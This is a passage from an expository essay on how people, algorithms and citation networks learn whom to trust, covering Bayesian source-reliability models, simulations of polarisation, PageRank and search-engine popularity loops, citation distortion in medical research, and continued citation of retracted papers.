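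The shortcut also makes the results depend on the order of the reports. If the same reports arrive as no, yes, yes, the shortcut gives a belief of 0.635 and a trust of 0.451, while the exact answers stay at 0.617 and 0.390. Exact trust depends only on the number of yes and no reports. A reliable source would produce either sequence with probability 0.08, and an unreliable one with probability 0.125.

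These differences are tiny, and three reports might suggest that the shortcut is harmless. Longer runs of reports from the same source show otherwise.

| Reports, in order | Belief, shortcut | Trust, shortcut | Belief, exact | Trust, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yes | 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 yes, then 10 no | 0.975 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 10 yes, then 30 no | 0.974 | near 0 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
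| 30 no, then 10 yes | near 0 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

Three quarters of the forty reports are noes, about the share expected from a reliable source when the claim is false. The exact method concludes that the source is reliable and the claim false, whichever order the reports come in. The shortcut gets this wrong if the yeses come first. They raise its belief in the claim almost to certainty, so each no then counts heavily against the source. After seven noes, trust is down to 0.06, and the remaining twenty-three have little effect. However many more arrive, the belief never falls below 0.97, a lock-in caused solely by the order of the reports.

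Olsson's full model also allows for sources that are wrong more often than right, which can make contrary evidence backfire. Suppose someone is 95% sure of a claim and starts with an expected reliability of two thirds for a source. Their uncertainty about that reliability follows a distribution that von Sydow and colleagues use in their simulations, in which each possible reliability is weighted in proportion to its size. The source then denies the claim three times. The first denial lowers the person's belief to 90.5% and the second to 89.6%. By then the source's expected reliability has dropped below one half, so the third denial counts in favour of the claim and raises the belief to 91.9%.

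Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw study a related mistake in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (2022). As Noor and Yang describe the model, people judge an expert's quality by Bayes' rule but fail to apply the rule when updating their beliefs about the question. This can lead to lasting disagreements about both the expert and the question.

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compared Olsson's model with that of Bovens and Hartmann. They concluded that important doubts remain about whether such models show how people ought to reason.

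### Simulated learners who update their trust

To be worthwhile, belief-based updating should at least give learners more accurate beliefs than never changing their trust would. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested this with simulated agents. Each isolated agent received ten pieces of evidence about a yes/no claim and initially assumed that the evidence was right 66% of the time. Some agents revised that figure using Olsson's rule, and others kept it fixed. Hahn and colleagues varied the evidence's true reliability and ran each setting 1,000 times.

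The two kinds of agent did about equally well overall. When the evidence was much better than chance, the agents who updated their trust did slightly worse. Updating didn't protect agents from evidence that was usually wrong either, although Olsson's model explicitly allows for such evidence. Von Sydow and the same two colleagues later called these results "disastrous".

The one large advantage of the fixed-trust agents is that their belief depends only on how many reports went each way. A yes followed by a no returns them to exactly the belief they held before. When agents update their trust, a few misleading early reports change how much weight they give every later report.

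Updating trust worked better when agents started with some knowledge. If their initial belief matched how often such claims were true, agents that updated their trust beat those that kept it fixed, though errors remained high under many conditions. Similarly, according to the notes to a published simulation, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the strategy helps if background knowledge is accurate enough and fails systematically when conditions are unfavourable. This makes sense because agents judge a source against their own beliefs, and background knowledge is the part of those beliefs that didn't come from the source.

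Von Sydow and colleagues then connected 50 agents in a network and let them share their opinions. The claim was always true, and each agent had a 10% chance per round of getting evidence from the world. When that evidence was right 66% of the time, the agents who updated their trust were ahead at first, but the fixed-trust agents overtook them within the 50 rounds. More updating groups than fixed-trust groups failed to approach the truth, and some split into camps with opposite beliefs. In a split group, agents can come to treat the other camp as reliably wrong, so its objections strengthen their view, as in the example of the three noes.

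Communication helped both kinds of agent in the short run. A lone agent with fixed trust learns slowly, but it should outperform them in the very long run if the evidence is right more than half the time, because it cannot get stuck in a feedback loop.

### Why a small bias can become a large error in trust

The errors described so far come from using a source's reports twice. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that a small bias people don't know they have in their own reasoning can leave their trust badly misplaced, even when they apply Bayes' rule and see an unlimited number of reports.

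In the model, a person follows the news on many separate questions, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election, but never learns the true answers. On each question, they compare what a source reports with their own reasoning, which may include personal experience. They believe their reasoning is noisy but unbiased.

Put every quantity on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Let ω be the truth on a question and *r* the answer that conservatives favour, which in fact has no correlation with the truth. The source's report *s* and the person's own reasoning *x* are then

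s = αω + βr + noise

x = aω + br + noise.

Here α is the source's accuracy and β its slant, while *a* and *b* are the accuracy and bias of the person's own reasoning. Accuracy in this model means correlation with the truth, rather than the share of claims that are correct. A positive slant or bias favours the conservative answer, and a negative one favours the liberal answer.

The simplest case is a person who doesn't know which answer each side favours, so *r* is unobserved. All they can learn about a source is how closely its reports track their own reasoning. Since the noise terms are independent, that correlation is

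ρ = aα + bβ.

The person assumes that *b* is zero, so they expect the correlation to be aα. They know *a*, and therefore estimate the source's accuracy as

ρ / a = α + bβ/a.

This matches the paper's formula, in which the first term is the source's true accuracy and the second is the error. The error depends on the ratio of the person's bias to the person's accuracy, so even a tiny bias can cause a large error if the person's accuracy is also low.

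For example, let *a* be 0.1 and *b* be 0, 0.05 or −0.05. Even among the biased people, politics accounts for only 0.25% of the variation in reasoning (0.05 squared).

| Source | Accuracy α | Slant β | Trust if b = 0 | Trust if b = 0.05 | Trust if b = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conservative | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Liberal | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.65 |

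A person with a slight conservative bias trusts the conservative source more than a neutral source that is twice as accurate. The two sources' correlations with the person's own judgments are nearly equal, at 0.065 and 0.060. But someone who knows that their own reasoning is weak expects even an excellent source to match it only slightly, so they treat small differences as highly informative. They divide each correlation by 0.1, the accuracy of their reasoning, which makes the difference ten times as large and gives trust values of 0.65 and 0.60. If their reasoning had an accuracy of 0.5 and the same bias, their trust in the conservative source would be only 0.37.

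Without the bias, the estimates are exactly right even if the person's reasoning is weak, because the noise averages out over enough questions. A biased person also judges a neutral source correctly, because the error term disappears when β is zero. The damage comes from errors that the person and the source share, much as it came from copying in truth discovery.

Unlike with the shortcut, the person reaches the same wrong trust scores from almost any initial opinion of the sources, so restarting with a different opinion would not reveal the problem. More reports don't help either. Gentzkow and colleagues keep the bias fixed, but suggest that trust and beliefs might diverge even further if people's ideology also fed back into their reasoning.

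Gentzkow and colleagues show that a person with no trusted yardstick could never work out whether a source tends to be right, tends to be wrong or is unrelated to the truth. Simply doubting oneself more is therefore not a full solution. The yardstick could be the person's own reasoning, or what their mother, the Bible or scientists say. The main results also hold if people admit to a small bias.

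When people do know which answer each side favours, the errors spread. The person with the slight conservative bias notices that their conclusions often match the conservative position, and comes to believe that the truth has a correlation of 0.5 (*b*/*a*) with that position, when the real correlation is zero. They then see the neutral source as slanted towards the liberals, with an apparent slant of −0.35.

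People may also become overconfident in their own reasoning. If the neutral source's accuracy were above about 0.87, the observed correlations would be impossible for someone with unbiased reasoning and an accuracy of only 0.1. A person unsure of their own accuracy would therefore conclude that their reasoning is better than they thought. In one version of the model, they would give a perfectly accurate source a trust of 0.89, but fully trust a source with an accuracy of 0.89 and a conservative slant of 0.45.

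### Why diverse sources may not help

Reading widely is a common remedy for one-sided trust. In the model, it can either reduce or increase disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues compare people who read only their most trusted source with people who read all three available sources. One source is neutral, the other two have equal and opposite slants, and none has random noise.

Suppose the two partisan sources have slants of 0.9 and −0.9, and the readers have the same small biases as before. The partisan sources are too extreme even for the biased readers, so people who read only one source all choose the neutral one and agree completely. People who read all three mix them to suit their own bias, and their disagreement is 0.2 on a scale from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (perfectly opposed beliefs).

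If the slants are only 0.7 and −0.7, people who read one source prefer the partisan one on their own side, and they disagree by 0.44. If they read all three, they disagree by 0.2, because the mixture is less slanted than the single source. So reading several sources helps people whose favourite source is more extreme than they are, but it doesn't correct the standard they use to weigh the sources.

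Trust can also change what sources publish. In the model, when there are equal numbers of conservative and liberal readers, a single profit-seeking outlet reports accurately and neutrally to keep the trust of both sides. If enough competitors can enter the market cheaply, some of them adopt the slant that partisan readers trust most. This is part of a publication loop, which competition makes worse in this case.

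Gentzkow and colleagues cite surveys and psychological studies to support their assumptions, but they don't measure *a* or *b* for real people. Their results show what a small bias could do, but not how much real disagreement it explains.

### How people judge advisers without feedback

Psychologists can more closely control the beliefs people use to judge a source. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) reports three experiments in which people judged which of two boxes, shown for 0.16 seconds, contained more dots. Participants gave an answer and said how confident they were, heard a recorded adviser's opinion and then gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71% of the time.

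In each experiment, about half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. Pescetelli and Yeung measured trust through ratings of the advisers and through how far an adviser's opinion changed a participant's answer or confidence, which they called influence.

They suspected that people use confidence as a substitute for feedback. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer can reason that an adviser who disagrees has a 20% chance of being right. The two-step shortcut updates trust in essentially this way. Counting agreements would be cruder. If a person is right 70% of the time, independent advisers with accuracies of 80% and 60% would agree with them 62% and 54% of the time, so a 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement.

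**Independent advice.** The first experiment had 46 participants, half of whom received feedback. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence didn't predict whether she was right. Participants trusted advisers more when they were more accurate and when their confidence was informative, and feedback made no detectable difference. However, the groups were small. Without feedback, the effects were clear in the measure of influence but fell just short of statistical significance in the ratings.

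**Advisers who share the participant's mistakes.** The second experiment, again with 46 people in two equal groups, varied advisers' accuracy and agreement independently. Advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant's first answer either 80% or 60% of the time, in all four combinations. The inaccurate but agreeable adviser agreed with 79% of a participant's correct answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so her agreement was, if anything, slight evidence that the answer was wrong.

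Without feedback, people gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and the ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers did have somewhat more influence on people's answers, though agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most in the ratings, but people still preferred advisers who agreed with them to equally accurate ones who didn't.

**Agreement when the participant is confident.** The third experiment used data from 48 of the 50 people recruited, of whom 25 had feedback and 23 did not. Its three advisers were equally accurate (70%) and agreed with participants equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed with a participant's correct answers. One agreed 80% of the time when the participant was confident and 60% when the participant was unsure, one did the reverse, and one agreed 70% of the time regardless.

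Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed with them when they were confident. With feedback, they preferred the one who agreed when they were unsure, which was more useful advice. This reversal is the best evidence that people use their own confidence to judge others, although in the group without feedback the difference between these two advisers' ratings was not statistically significant. That group also gave the lowest ratings to the adviser who agreed at a constant rate, which the researchers' model did not predict.

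Across the three experiments, a model that weighted agreement by confidence matched the final confidence of people who received no feedback better than a model that only counted agreements. The improvement was statistically reliable but small.

### From individual trust to separate camps

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of agents that judge one another this way. Each agent repeatedly decided whether something was type A or type B. Both types were equally common, but half of the agents started by expecting more A's and the other half more B's. The two halves were equally accurate on average. After 500 of the 1,000 rounds, agents could also revise these expectations based on experience.

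When agents received feedback after every decision, their initial biases soon disappeared. Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their bias. Even then, the biases faded if agents chose partners at random and gave everyone's advice full weight, because each agent heard both sides equally, but they could persist if agents gave more weight to those they trusted.

The biases lasted longest when agents also used trust to choose whom to consult. Without random noise in the agents' perceptions, some bias survived even with feedback on 80% of decisions. With feedback on fewer than about 40%, the biases grew, and the groups could end up at opposite extremes. Random noise weakened this effect, partly because it made agents trust everyone less.

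According to *Network effects of advisor choice*, participants in experiments at the same laboratory tended to pick advisers who agreed with them, which suggests that real people make the choice that causes the problem.

### When confidence spreads through a group

Trust can also depend on how sure an adviser seems at the moment, without any record of past performance. Bontemps and Banerjee (2026), in *Learning Whom to Trust*, model a group whose members repeatedly choose between two options and learn from the rewards. Members are more confident in a choice when they made it quickly and the difference between the options seemed large, and other members give confident choices more weight. The network of who hears whom stays fixed, and nobody builds a reputation.

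The model has a threshold above which social influence amplifies small leads. Suppose one option gains a slight lead by chance. Its popularity makes it look better to everyone, in proportion to the strength of social influence, λ. At the model's default settings, the next round of choices shifts by 6 times that amount. Those choices then count in proportion to the choosers' confidence, which is 1/4 when the options look about equally good. Each round therefore multiplies the lead by 6 × 1/4 × λ, or 1.5λ. A small lead fades if λ is below 2/3 and grows if λ is above it, whichever option is really better. The model of Qiu and colleagues has a similar tipping point in the two-way influence between people and an AI adviser.

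Bontemps and Banerjee then simulated 400 agents in two communities. With almost no social influence, many groups had not settled on an option by the end of the run. With social influence (λ) between about 0.27 and 0.53, most groups agreed on the better option, because members who had already found it helped the others correct their mistakes. As influence grew stronger still, more groups became fixed on the worse option, because early mistakes spread before enough rewards had come in to correct them. Early in one set of runs, the average confidence behind a wrong choice was 0.73, against 0.98 for a right one, so wrong choices were less persuasive but still persuasive enough to spread.

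Compared with the same agents learning alone, social learning cut the group's total losses from about 7,400 to 450 in one setting. In another setting, where influence was stronger, it raised them from about 4,800 to 12,000. The threshold is only a guide to where this danger begins, because it applies to small leads. A large enough early lead can lock in just below it.

Confidence only partly explains why groups in the model settle on the worse option. In a setting where 83% of groups did so, making agents ignore each other's confidence reduced this to 73%, and removing the influence of others' earlier choices reduced it to zero. Confidence also protected groups, because confident agents in the model learn more from disappointing results. When Bontemps and Banerjee removed that feature, 99% of groups settled on the worse option. Changing the formula for confidence eliminated these failures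 in that setting, so the failure rates depend heavily on how the model defines confidence.

When influence was strong and the two communities had frequent contact, a confident mistake in one tended to spread to the other, and everyone settled on the worse option. When they had little contact, the communities often settled on different options, in which case at least one of them was right.

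## Ranking sources by links and citations

Truth discovery and belief-based updating both rate a source by its claims. Search engines and citation indexes can rank sources without examining their claims, by counting the links or citations between them. A link takes a little effort and usually comes from someone who has seen the page, so it is some evidence of the page's quality. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because people also link to pages that are funny, convenient or wrong.

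### PageRank on a fixed set of links

PageRank, the formula on which Google built its search engine, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. Suppose there are *N* pages, and page *q* has a score PR(*q*) and contains *c*(*q*) links. The score of page *p* is

PR(p) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ PR(q)/c(q),

where the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The constant α, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. *Advanced Linear Algebra with Applications* (2026) explains it with an imaginary surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability α and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

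The scores appear on both sides of the formula, so a program starts with a guess and applies the formula repeatedly. In an example with four pages, A links to B and C, B links to C, C links to A, and D links to C. The table shows the results when the program starts by giving the whole score of 1 to A, and when it starts by giving it to D.

| Page | Linked from | Start on A, 1 round | Start on A, 10 rounds | Start on D, 1 round | Start on D, 10 rounds | Final score |
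|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.038 | 0.374 | 0.038 | 0.380 | 0.373 |
| B | A | 0.463 | 0.193 | 0.038 | 0.193 | 0.196 |
| C | A, B, D | 0.463 | 0.396 | 0.888 | 0.389 | 0.394 |
| D | none | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

A has only one incoming link but finishes almost level with C, because that link is C's only outgoing link and carries C's whole vote. In one version, D starts with the entire score and loses it immediately, because nothing links to it.

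Any two starting points lead to the same scores. Subtracting the formula for one set of scores from the formula for the other cancels the term (1 − α)/*N* and leaves α times the previous differences, passed along the links. Dividing and adding these differences can't increase their total size, so with α = 0.85, each round shrinks the total gap to at most 85% of its previous size. After 50 rounds, at most 0.85⁵⁰ of the original gap remains, or about 0.0003, regardless of the number of pages. Sahu, Kothapalli and Banerjee (2021), in *Effect of stepwise adjustment of Damping factor upon PageRank*, estimate that it takes about 43 rounds to reach a tolerance of one in a thousand and 85 for one in a million.

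So PageRank estimates scores in a loop, but the loop doesn't lock in early errors, because the links stay the same whatever the scores are and each page always passes on the same fraction of its score. In the employer example, by contrast, the scores changed the answers that the program used to judge the sources.

A single solution can still be a bad one. If the owner of D creates six new pages that link only to D, its score rises from 15% of the average page's score to 92%, from every starting point. This is the link version of copying. (A variant called TrustRank tries to limit it by starting from pages that people have checked.)

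### When rank attracts links

The publication loop begins when a page's rank affects how many links it receives. Frieze et al. (2007), in *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment*, call this a "virtuous circle of limelight". A proper test for the loop would have to rerun the history of the web, because rerunning PageRank alone uses links that earlier rankings have already influenced.

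In a simple model called the Pólya urn, two equally good sources, A and B, start with one link each. New links arrive one at a time, and each goes to A or B with a probability equal to that source's current share of the links.

The first three new links go to A, A and B, in that order, with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The orders A, B, A and B, A, A are equally likely, so A gets exactly two of the three with probability 1/4. The probabilities that A gets none, one or all three are also 1/4 each. Every split remains equally likely however many links arrive, so A's final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a fifth of cases, one of the two sources ends up with more than 90% of the links by luck alone.

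The shares also stabilize within each history. The thousandth link changes them by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a latecomer sees a stable ranking and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Early luck matters much less when the sources start with more links. If each source starts with ten links, both end up with between 30% and 70% of the links in about 93% of histories, compared with 40% when each starts with one. The chance that either source ends up with more than 90% falls below one in 100,000.

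The outcome also depends on how strongly links attract more links. Suppose a source's chance of getting the next link is proportional to its number of links raised to the power γ. The standard urn has γ = 1. If γ is below 1, the leader tends to get a smaller share of new links than it has of existing ones, and the two sources drift towards equality. If γ is above 1, one of them eventually gets every new link.

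The difference matters most when one source is better. Suppose A has 100 links and B has only one, but readers who see B are twice as likely to link to it. With γ = 1, and ignoring chance, B catches up when both have about 10,000 links, so the early lead distorts the ranking for a long time but not permanently. With γ = 2, B has only about a 2% chance of ever gaining a second link. The early error is locked in because almost nobody sees B, even though it is available the whole time.

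The sociologist Robert Merton described the "Matthew effect" in 1968, arguing that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price built a mathematical model in which papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed the same rule for networks such as the web in 1999 and named it preferential attachment. New pages keep arriving in their model, so older pages have an advantage. A page that joined when the network was 1% of its present size has on average ten times as many links as one that has just arrived.

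None of these models has a variable for whether a source is right. They show that links can become very unequally distributed even when sources don't differ in quality, but a particular popular source may still deserve its links.

### Do search engines make popular pages more dominant?

*Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity* (Cho and Roy, 2004) combines a measurement with a model, and the alarming number people remember comes from the model.

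Cho and Roy downloaded the pages of 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared about 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most incoming links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received virtually none. Preferential attachment would produce this pattern even without search engines, and Cho and Roy acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two effects because they couldn't stop people from using search engines. In relative terms, pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles grew faster than the very top pages, mainly because they had fewer links to begin with.

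The model compares two imaginary webs. In one, people only follow links, so visits to a page are proportional to its popularity (the fraction of users who like it). In the other, everyone uses one search engine that always lists the same pages in order of popularity. Cho and Roy worked out the effect in two steps:

- From the query logs of the search engine AltaVista, they took the chance of a click to be proportional to rank^(−3/2), so the tenth result gets about 3% as many clicks as the first.
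- From a crawl of roughly 100 million pages, they estimated that a page's rank is proportional to its PageRank to the power −3/2.

Together these make visits proportional to popularity raised to the power 9/4. A page with popularity 0.9 gets 140 times as many visits as one with popularity 0.1, rather than the nine times it would get if visits were proportional to popularity.

They then tracked a new page that everybody would like but only one user in 100 million knows about at first. The page takes 25 units of time to become popular when people follow links and 1,650 when they rely on the search engine, 66 times as long. Once it is noticed, it becomes popular almost instantly.

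The factor of 66 depends heavily on how obscure the page is at the start. If one user in 10 million knew the page at the start instead, Cho and Roy's formula would give a wait of about 93 units, only around four times as long as without a search engine. The good page also eventually becomes popular, so the model predicts a very long delay rather than lock-in, though a delay of decades may amount to the same thing for the page's owner.

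Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues checked the prediction against traffic in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). They used Yahoo data to estimate the number of links to each of 28,164 web pages, and data from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar, to estimate the number of visits. When they repeated Cho and Roy's calculation with these data, they got an exponent of 1.8, but actual traffic grew more slowly than the number of links. A power law didn't fit the whole curve well, though part of it followed an exponent of about 0.8.

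The next table shows what each exponent means. The last column gives the chance that a source with 60% of the links gets the next one, if visits turn into links at a constant rate.

| Relation between links and visits | Exponent | Visits to a page with ten times the links | Next link goes to the 60% leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured traffic (Fortunato and colleagues) | 0.8 | 6 times | 58% |
| Following links only | 1 | 10 times | 60% |
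| Simple search model (Fortunato and colleagues) | 1.8 | 63 times | 67% |
| Simple search model (Cho and Roy) | 2.25 | 178 times | 71% |

Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that people search for different things. A page that ranks ten-millionth on the whole web may rank first for a query that matches only five pages. Their model reproduced the traffic data over four orders of magnitude when they added the real variation in the number of results per query. They conclude that search engines give new sites a better chance of being discovered than links alone would, provided the sites cover specific topics that people search for.

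However, they compared traffic and links at a single point in time and didn't observe whether visits led to new links, which is the other half of the loop. They mention that people may have less reason to link to a page that is already easy to find, which would weaken the loop further. The traffic also included visits from links, bookmarks and emails, so it doesn't measure the effect of search alone. *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018), a later study of web traffic, supports their main finding. It found a bias towards popular sites in every kind of online activity, but the bias was no stronger in search engines than on other platforms.

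I think the two results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest.

Varied queries spread traffic across topics, but not between two sources that answer the same question. Cho and Roy write that their model describes the pages returned for a single query, such as "XML". An accurate page and an inaccurate one about the same disease compete for the same few places at the top, and the steeper exponents may still apply to that competition.

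Both studies are also old, and links now matter less to Google. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content* reports that PageRank is only one part of a larger quality score. According to court documents quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, Google also trains Navboost, one of its ranking systems, on 13 months of data about what users do with search results. This creates a shorter loop, in which a high position brings clicks and the clicks feed back into the ranking without anyone adding a link. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (Pandey, Roy and colleagues, 2005) proposed weakening such loops by partly randomising the order of results.

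### How a medical belief gained authority

Scientific citations are easier to study than web links, because papers have dates and readers can check what each citation supports. The neurologist Steven Greenberg checked the citations behind one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers state that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed this belief, and the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

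Ten of the papers reported relevant experimental data from patients. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

The critical evidence was substantial. In three papers from independent laboratories, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two of the other critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, which suggests that people avoided citing critical papers because of the findings rather than the researchers. That laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers on the question, although it made 104 citations about β amyloid to other experimental papers.

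Greenberg describes three main kinds of distortion.

**Citation bias** means ignoring papers that conflict with the claim. It also affected the papers that presented animals and cell cultures as models of the disease. They cited the patient data 32 times, and 31 of those citations went to the four papers that supported the claim.

**Amplification** means spreading a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. The critical side ended with 21 citations and 28 paths. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. Paths multiply whenever a review cites several papers and several papers cite the review, so a huge number of paths doesn't mean a huge amount of evidence.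 Most of them lead back to the same few experiments, much as the copied employer lists led back to source C.

**Invention** covers several ways of creating support that isn't there. One paper found no β amyloid or its precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 supportive paths. In other cases, papers cited a hypothesis as fact. An early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it as stating that they come first.

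The belief also affected funding. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals through a freedom of information request and found citation bias or invention in eight of them. Funding research that assumes a claim is true tends to produce more papers that repeat the claim, which reinforces the belief.

To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the available critical evidence. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities, by the same kind of calculation search engines use to find authoritative pages. The simulation resembles the restart test because it changes only the citing habits and keeps the experiments the same. But it forces authors to cite the critical papers, so part of those papers' gain in authority follows from the setup.

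Greenberg's study shows that the belief had more authority than the evidence justified, but it didn't test whether the belief is true. It also covers only one belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common the problem is. Some authors may not have known about the critical papers, because no review mentioned them. Greenberg suggests that this was an information cascade, in which people adopt the prevailing view instead of relying on their own information. Language models that recommend references may add to such cascades, because they tend to suggest papers that are already highly cited.

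### Retracted papers still get citations

Retraction is a stronger test of whether citations correct themselves, because a journal has publicly withdrawn the paper. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later. The retracted papers still received about two citations each in that second year.

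*Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* suggests that retraction wasn't associated with a decline in citations. About 30% of the retracted papers with any citations had more after retraction than before. But the review used running totals, which can't go down. Estimating what would have happened without retraction requires a comparison with similar papers, and that comparison shows that retraction has a large effect on citations.

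Popularity can spread an error, but it also seems to help correct it once somebody issues a correction. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) matched 5,256 retracted papers with others that had the same number of citations up to the retraction year. The most cited retracted papers lost the most citations afterwards. Their relative losses also tended to be larger, though not every difference between groups was statistically significant. The study tests a model in which news of a retraction interests mainly people who have heard the original claim. The news therefore spreads well if many people know the claim, but may never reach isolated believers if few do.

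### Attention is not the same as belief

An author can cite a paper without believing it, and some citations of retracted work are warnings. A retracted paper's citation count can therefore stay steady after researchers stop believing it, or fall while they still do. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that retracted papers with a lot of news coverage gained citations after retraction. It suggests that some of these citations came from critics and others from researchers who hadn't seen the retraction notice.

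The text around a citation gives better evidence. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Retraction hardly changed where and how authors cited the papers in their articles. *Post retraction citations in context* (Bar-Ilan and Halevi, 2017) examined 238 citing documents and found that the vast majority of citations were positive.

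Notorious retracted papers are cited differently from obscure ones. Hsiao and Schneider cite an analysis of Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. Of the citations from 2011 to 2018, 72% acknowledged the retraction. The paper was still widely cited but no longer trusted, whereas many obscure retracted papers are cited far less than before but are still trusted by those who cite them. A citation that omits the retraction doesn't prove that the citing author holds a false belief, because the author may be citing a method or a statement that other research supports.

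Refuting a paper without retracting it has less effect on its citations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers whose results other researchers had failed to reproduce, and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, examined four well-known psychological effects, including the idea that self-control runs out with use. The replications had between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the originals and found effects close to zero. Afterwards, favourable citations of the originals fell only slightly, unfavourable ones rose slightly, and most articles that cited an original didn't mention the replication.

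This is closer to evidence of persistent belief, because Hardwicke and colleagues read each citation and classified its attitude. Still, a failed replication doesn't settle a question the way a fraud investigation might. About half of the authors who cited the replication and still favoured the original study gave reasons. The articles that omitted the replication are more worrying, because their readers had no chance to weigh the two studies.

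False results can also do damage when nobody cites them individually, because a meta-analysis combines the numbers from many trials into one estimate. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses after removing retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 reviews with conclusions distorted by the retracted trials appeared in 157 clinical guideline documents. Some of these reviews may predate the retractions, in which case the reviewers made no mistake at the time, but the error persists because nobody recalculates the result.

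A ranking based on total citations has a similar weakness. A retracted paper keeps its citations, and a critical citation adds as much to the total as an approving one. Citation links do contain some information about unreliability, however. Mohasel Arjomandi used a January 2024 snapshot of citation links to find which of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited work that journals had already retracted. Both the earlier and later retractions came from an October 2026 copy of a retraction database, so a few of the earlier notices may not have been visible in January 2024. Of the papers with one retracted reference, 0.27% were later retracted, compared with 0.035% of those with none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of later retraction. But retracted references were a poor way to identify bad papers. Journals later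 retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers with the most retracted references, and 84% of all the papers they later retracted cited no retracted work.

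## When trust decides which sources are consulted

A later critic can still find a neglected paper in the library, as Greenberg did. In the selection loop, however, a system stops consulting a source it distrusts, so it never sees that source's evidence.

Suppose a system checks each new source twice against known answers and drops any source that is wrong both times. A source that is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of failing both checks, so the system drops about 40 out of every 1,000 such sources. Most of what they publish later would be right and would help correct the system's judgment of them, but the system no longer reads it.

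The opposite mistake, trusting a poor source, doesn't last. Out of 1,000 poor sources that are right only 40% of the time, 160 pass both checks and start with a perfect record. Because the system keeps consulting them, their scores will be close to 40% after a hundred more checks.

A more lenient rule loses fewer good sources but keeps more poor ones. If the system drops a source only when it makes errors in all of its first three checks, it loses only 8 of the good sources but keeps 784 of the poor ones instead of 640. A rule that drops a source after two errors in a row at any point would eventually drop every source that sometimes makes mistakes. The good sources would last 30 checks on average and the poor ones between four and five.

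### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

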